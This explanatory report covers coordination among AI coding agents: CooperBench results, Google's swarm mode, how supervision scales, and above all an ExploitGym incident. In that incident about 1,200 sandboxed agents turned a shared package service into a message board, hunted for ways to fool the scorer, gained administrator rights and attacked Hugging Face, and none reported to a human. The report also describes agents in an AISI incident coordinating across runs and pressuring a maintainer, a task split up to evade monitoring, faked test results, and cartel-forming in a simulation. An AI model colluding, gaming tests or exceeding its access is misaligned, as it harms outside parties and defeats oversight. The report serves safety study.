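Agents with separate workspaces could try to get the same benefit by telling each other what they are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source libraries. Two agents started from the same code in separate containers, and each had to add one feature. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

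Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Letting agents message each other significantly reduced merge conflicts with four of the five models, but did not significantly change joint success with any of them. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what the code should do. Agents were fairly good at agreeing where to edit. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But in one case, two agents successfully divided the lines of a file without ever discussing what values their code should use. In the shop, A and B could split pricing.py after line 20, and the T-shirt would still cost $19.95.

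The researchers also read the records of 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, an agent had its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner couldn't check earlier because it couldn't open the first agent's files.

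In a shared folder, the partner could have looked at the code. *CooperBench* therefore shows that messages are a poor substitute for seeing the code, but it didn't test messages between agents that can also see each other's files. Its models date from 2025, but Mediratta and colleagues later found similar problems with Claude Opus 4.8.

On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Adding agents probably also added features that had to work together, so the extra communication may explain only part of the decline.

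Discussion can also take longer than the work it is about. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal trial that gave 50 agents three hours to build a Minecraft settlement. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. Those 44 minutes of agent time were about half a percent of the 9,000 available, so the anecdote doesn't show how much time the whole group lost to such discussions.

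### Google's swarm mode

Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, combines a message board with separate workspaces. Google released a preview of Antigravity's swarm mode on 10 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026). A user types /swarm with a description of the job. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* explains that named agents then divide the task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks the results.

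In Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, the head of Antigravity says the agents have isolated workspaces "so edits never collide", and verifier agents run tests and challenge the proposed changes. He suggests this setup for jobs too large for one session, such as a migration across dozens of files. The user can give planning and verification to a stronger model and routine edits to faster ones.

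International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports that Google tested swarm mode internally for five weeks before the preview. Google's figures of 19% faster work and 24% lower usage are for Orchestrator, a different feature that switches between two models within one task, so they don't measure how well swarm mode works.

In the web shop, A would learn about the change to cents only if B posted it on the board and A read it before writing the coupon. The pairs in *CooperBench* often failed at this kind of exchange. A verifier could still catch the error with the $19.95 T-shirt if it tested the combined code.

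## Supervising many agents that message each other

Agents in Google's swarm mode or in a Claude Code team can message each other without going through a parent. This spares the parent some work, but the group can agree on something that neither the parent nor a person has seen. Supervision also gets harder because messages can take many more routes.

### Counting the channels

If *n* sub-agents communicate only with their parent, there are *n* channels. If they can all message each other directly, there is one channel for every pair of agents. As in the earlier estimate of overlapping edits, the number of pairs is

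*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Sub-agents | Channels through a parent | Direct channels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 719,400 |

The three agents in the web shop have three channels either way. Between ten agents and 100, the number of direct channels grows 110-fold.

The formula gives the number of possible channels between agents, but in a large group most pairs may never exchange a message. A message board also keeps all the messages in one place and is easier to read than thousands of private conversations. But any agent may act on any post, so a supervisor may have to search every agent's record to find out what a message led to.

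### What one agent's record leaves out

Suppose agents A and C share a board while they work on the shop. A has access to the real orders, and C can send email. A copies 50 real orders into a file to test its coupons and posts the file on the board as "test orders". C then attaches the file to a test invoice and sends it to an outside address. Each agent's record looks harmless by itself, because A's data never left the company and C seems to have emailed only test orders. Only someone who follows the file from one record to the other will discover that customers' details have leaked.

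People can also split up a task to hide its purpose. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group called GTG-1002 that used Claude for espionage. Claude divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and Claude sub-agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed against this tactic. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that followed each agent separately failed against similar attacks.

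He concludes that a group of agents may lack the good properties of its members. For example, every agent may stop when a person tells it to, but the project will continue if each hands over its work first.

### Sending every message through the parent

If all messages go through the parent, a person can read them in one record. The parent can also hold back a message or add to it. When B reports that it is changing prices to cents, the parent can tell A and C at once. The parent can also ask C why C needs to send an email outside the company.

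However, reading and forwarding messages takes the parent time. Suppose each sub-agent sends a message every five minutes, and the parent takes ten seconds to read and forward one. The parent can handle six messages a minute, which is enough for 30 agents. With 100 agents, 20 messages arrive every minute, so the queue grows by 14 messages a minute. If each message is 200 tokens long, the 100 agents would send 240,000 tokens an hour, more than Anthropic's research system could keep in its lead agent's context. Cursor's merging agent caused the same kind of delay.

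A large group can have several layers of parents, as in Cursor's system of planners and subplanners. Each parent has fewer messages to read, but the one at the top sees mostly summaries, and a detail that one sub-agent needs from another may get lost on the way. A parent that misunderstands a message can also pass the mistake to everyone. Someone has to supervise the parent too, since in the GTG-1002 operation the harmful plan came from the top.

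A compromise is to let agents message each other directly and keep a copy of every message for a monitor. This avoids the queue, but an agent may act on a message before the monitor has read it. It also works only if the agents have no other way to communicate.

### How isolated agents found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software packages from the same internal service.

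Some of the agents' tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and some searched the package service. They noticed traces of other agents there and discovered that they could leave each other short notes.

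OpenAI let outside researchers investigate what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into parts of its production systems and copied private data and code.

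The 70,000 messages and files average about 7 a minute over the seven days from 7 to 13 July, or nearly 10 a minute if counted over only the last five days, when the main board existed. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. Three hours after the first post on the board, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages.

The investigators could not understand the messages from the text alone and had to trace them back to the agents that wrote and read them. Most messages were a few abbreviated words strung together, such as a request for ideas about a particular flaw. Other agents often understood them immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

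The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject those answers. Hundreds of agents worked on this problem for days. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

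### Teams, holds and vetoes on the board

The agents had no parent, but some took on a parent's role. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It had taken over the notes of another agent that had the same task and was running out of budget. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

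The agents also invented rules like the claims described in the previous section. They named an owner for a shared resource, asked others to hold off, and gave them a chance to veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the single-writer rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

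The board became difficult to read as it grew. At one point, the list of top-level messages alone was 14 megabytes, far too much for a model's context. Two agents independently thought of creating mailboxes, and after one of them started to receive messages, others copied the idea.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, but the investigators found one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Any board where agents can give each other orders has the same identity problem, even if the work is harmless.

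### The alert of 27 June

The agents had communicated through the package service for almost two months before the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet with help from the notes | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
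| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights on the service | Responders investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Their traffic made the service crash | OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | They started new boards | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | About 700 joined the attack | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–21 July | Some broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |

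The 27 June alert came from a tool that had detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, but OpenAI says its responders had found it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise the board or its significance when they dealt with the crash in July. This looks more like a failure of judgement and communication than of detection. The responders had probably never seen a group of agents behave this way, and OpenAI now says that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

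The restart also shows that erasing the messages achieved little. The first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were communicating through the new service by 17:00 the next day.

Stopping the agents themselves had a clearer effect. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but activity on the board fell sharply afterwards.

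### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions for any agent that thought about reporting the others to a human. They found between three and six cases, and none of those agents reported anything. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical.

One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board, as if the other agents had the authority to decide.

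A parent could address the first two reasons in its instructions by telling sub-agents what to report and giving them a way to report it. In the shop, C could have a command that sends a message straight to the owner. Nobody tested whether this would have helped in July. It might not have worked well, because most agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and reporting the others would have exposed their own cheating.

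Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another, but this did not affect the rest of the attack. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use. It asked the board first, another agent vetoed the plan, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied.

### How reliable the investigation is

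The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, so they left most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed sub-agents. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. All ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that some of them were deceptive.

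The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because at least 7% contained results that agents had faked, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published findings. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they note.

The tests were also unusual in that the models had reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't plan to release.

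OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym tests. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI ran these tests itself and calls some of the results preliminary. A model's rate also doesn't necessarily predict what an agent will do once hundreds of other agents have started an attack and posted the tools for it.

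### What made the agents join

Researchers have suggested three causes: training that taught agents to work for each other, imitation, and attempts to pass the test by any means.

OpenAI trains its leading models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this habit carried over to situations without the tool. In training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, other agents found them, and the resulting cooperation earned rewards. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned from that board directly.

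Anderson reports that OpenAI considers the agents' training as sub-agents an important reason they deferred to others. Some behaviour on the board fits this explanation. Coordinators recruited agents for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit had doubts, but reasoned that "We should obey collective". It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but apparently decided to go ahead after another agent pressured it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

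There are also signs that agents imitated each other. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. But they also got stolen credentials and working methods from the board, so an agent may have joined because others were doing it or because the attack had just become much easier.

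The third explanation is that the agents already had motives to cheat. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the research model, and that some of it had earned rewards. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a typical sample, and the 90% figure doesn't show how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same messages.

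Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst examine the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or systems | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
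| Helping the other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which the investigators didn't check in detail, suggest that most agents hoped to gain something for their own task, while a minority mentioned orders or helping others. But agents don't necessarily mention everything that influences them, and without the group most of them would have had neither the credentials nor the idea. All three explanations can also be true. An agent's wish to pass could have led it to the board, and its training could have made it more willing to follow what it read there.

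To separate the effect of the agents' own motives from that of the group, researchers could give the same board to agents that had never trained with others, and to agents whose tasks were solvable. If the agents with solvable tasks ignored the attack, the agents' own motives would matter most. If they joined too, group influence would be the greater concern.

### How misconduct spreads through a group

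Copies of one model can also fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving during a job. If these chances are independent, an average of one agent misbehaves per job, and the probability that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If instead a trigger that appears in 1% of jobs makes all 100 agents misbehave at once, the average is still one per job. Testing agents one at a time would not distinguish the two cases, because each agent would misbehave 1% of the time in both.

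According to Anderson, agents can pass a harmful idea to each other, or they can all read something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, that changes their behaviour. He therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, preferably one from another family. He also cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which harmful ideas spread between agents, but the risk was easy to reduce. The ideas in those experiments may have been less persuasive than ones that arise naturally in a large group.

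Anderson also argues that groups will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than single agents. Agents have more reason to recruit others for goals they can't reach alone, so over time more groups should form around such goals. The incident supports only part of this. Agents did look for others when they got stuck, but even with more than a thousand members, the group's goal was still to pass a test.

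### Agents that coordinated across separate runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident later that month. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes from its technical report on 122 runs of two cybersecurity challenges. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July.

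Anderson reports that some Mythos 5 agents coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. They also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given these agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. The incident is still relevant to isolation because a fresh sandbox for each run doesn't remove what an earlier agent left on a public website. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Keeping runs independent requires clearing or blocking every place where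 one run can leave something for the next.

Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model, so unauthorised coordination isn't limited to models trained with OpenAI's methods. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as sub-agents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. He considers the AISI incident the less serious of the two.

### What training agents to cooperate can achieve

Companies train models to work together because untrained models are bad at it. Yan said Cognition's agents failed to pass on discoveries because they lacked practice, and the pairs in *CooperBench* often ignored each other's plans. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a similar explanation from Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. He said earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside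 other agents, with tools for sending messages and a common goal.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Brown gives most of the credit to the model and says he wouldn't attribute even 10% of it to using many agents. He thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI didn't test this because of the cost.

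Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 also showed that the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley got results more favourable to teams, which scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time. There was also one task that only the team could solve. It is therefore still unclear whether teams can do things that a single agent with enough time can't.

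Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates the loss of efficiency with a parameter that economists use for human teams. In the usual formula, *n* agents work

*n*<sup>λ</sup>

times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At 0.6, ten agents are about 4 times as fast as one, and 100 are about 16 times as fast. The group of 100 also uses more than six times as much computing as a single agent would need for the same job. Going from ten agents to 100 thus makes the work four times as fast but creates 110 times as many direct channels.

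Better training might raise λ, but each kind of training has its own risks. Anderson warns that agents trained only to cooperate may follow a group too readily. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may hide work from each other or claim credit for others' work. Competition can make agents ruthless. In a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to protect Claude against hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Agents that stick firmly to their instructions can also cause trouble, as happened when three agents had conflicting orders to rewrite one backend.

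### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After 20 July, OpenAI first removed the shared package service from its research sandboxes. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and initially blocked all outgoing connections. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's 26 August report describes more permanent changes. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, so an agent that gets past one still faces the other. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still share. These measures address the weakness that the agents exploited, which was a package service shared by their otherwise separate sandboxes.

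OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, which previously focused on internal coding work, to cover training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement when it already knew the signs of the incident.

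An earlier alarm might not have stopped the test sooner, because people received a warning on 27 June and let it continue. OpenAI's new rule for its safety, security and research teams may therefore matter more than the monitor. They are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Staff will also have to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents. In August, some of the tools for this were still in development, including one that would automatically stop a test if nobody responded to an alert.

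OpenAI also plans to train its models to resist harmful messages from unverified sources. This will be difficult to get right, because agents still have to act on useful messages. In the web shop, C should refuse if an unknown agent asks it to send out customers' orders, but it should believe B's note that prices are now in cents.
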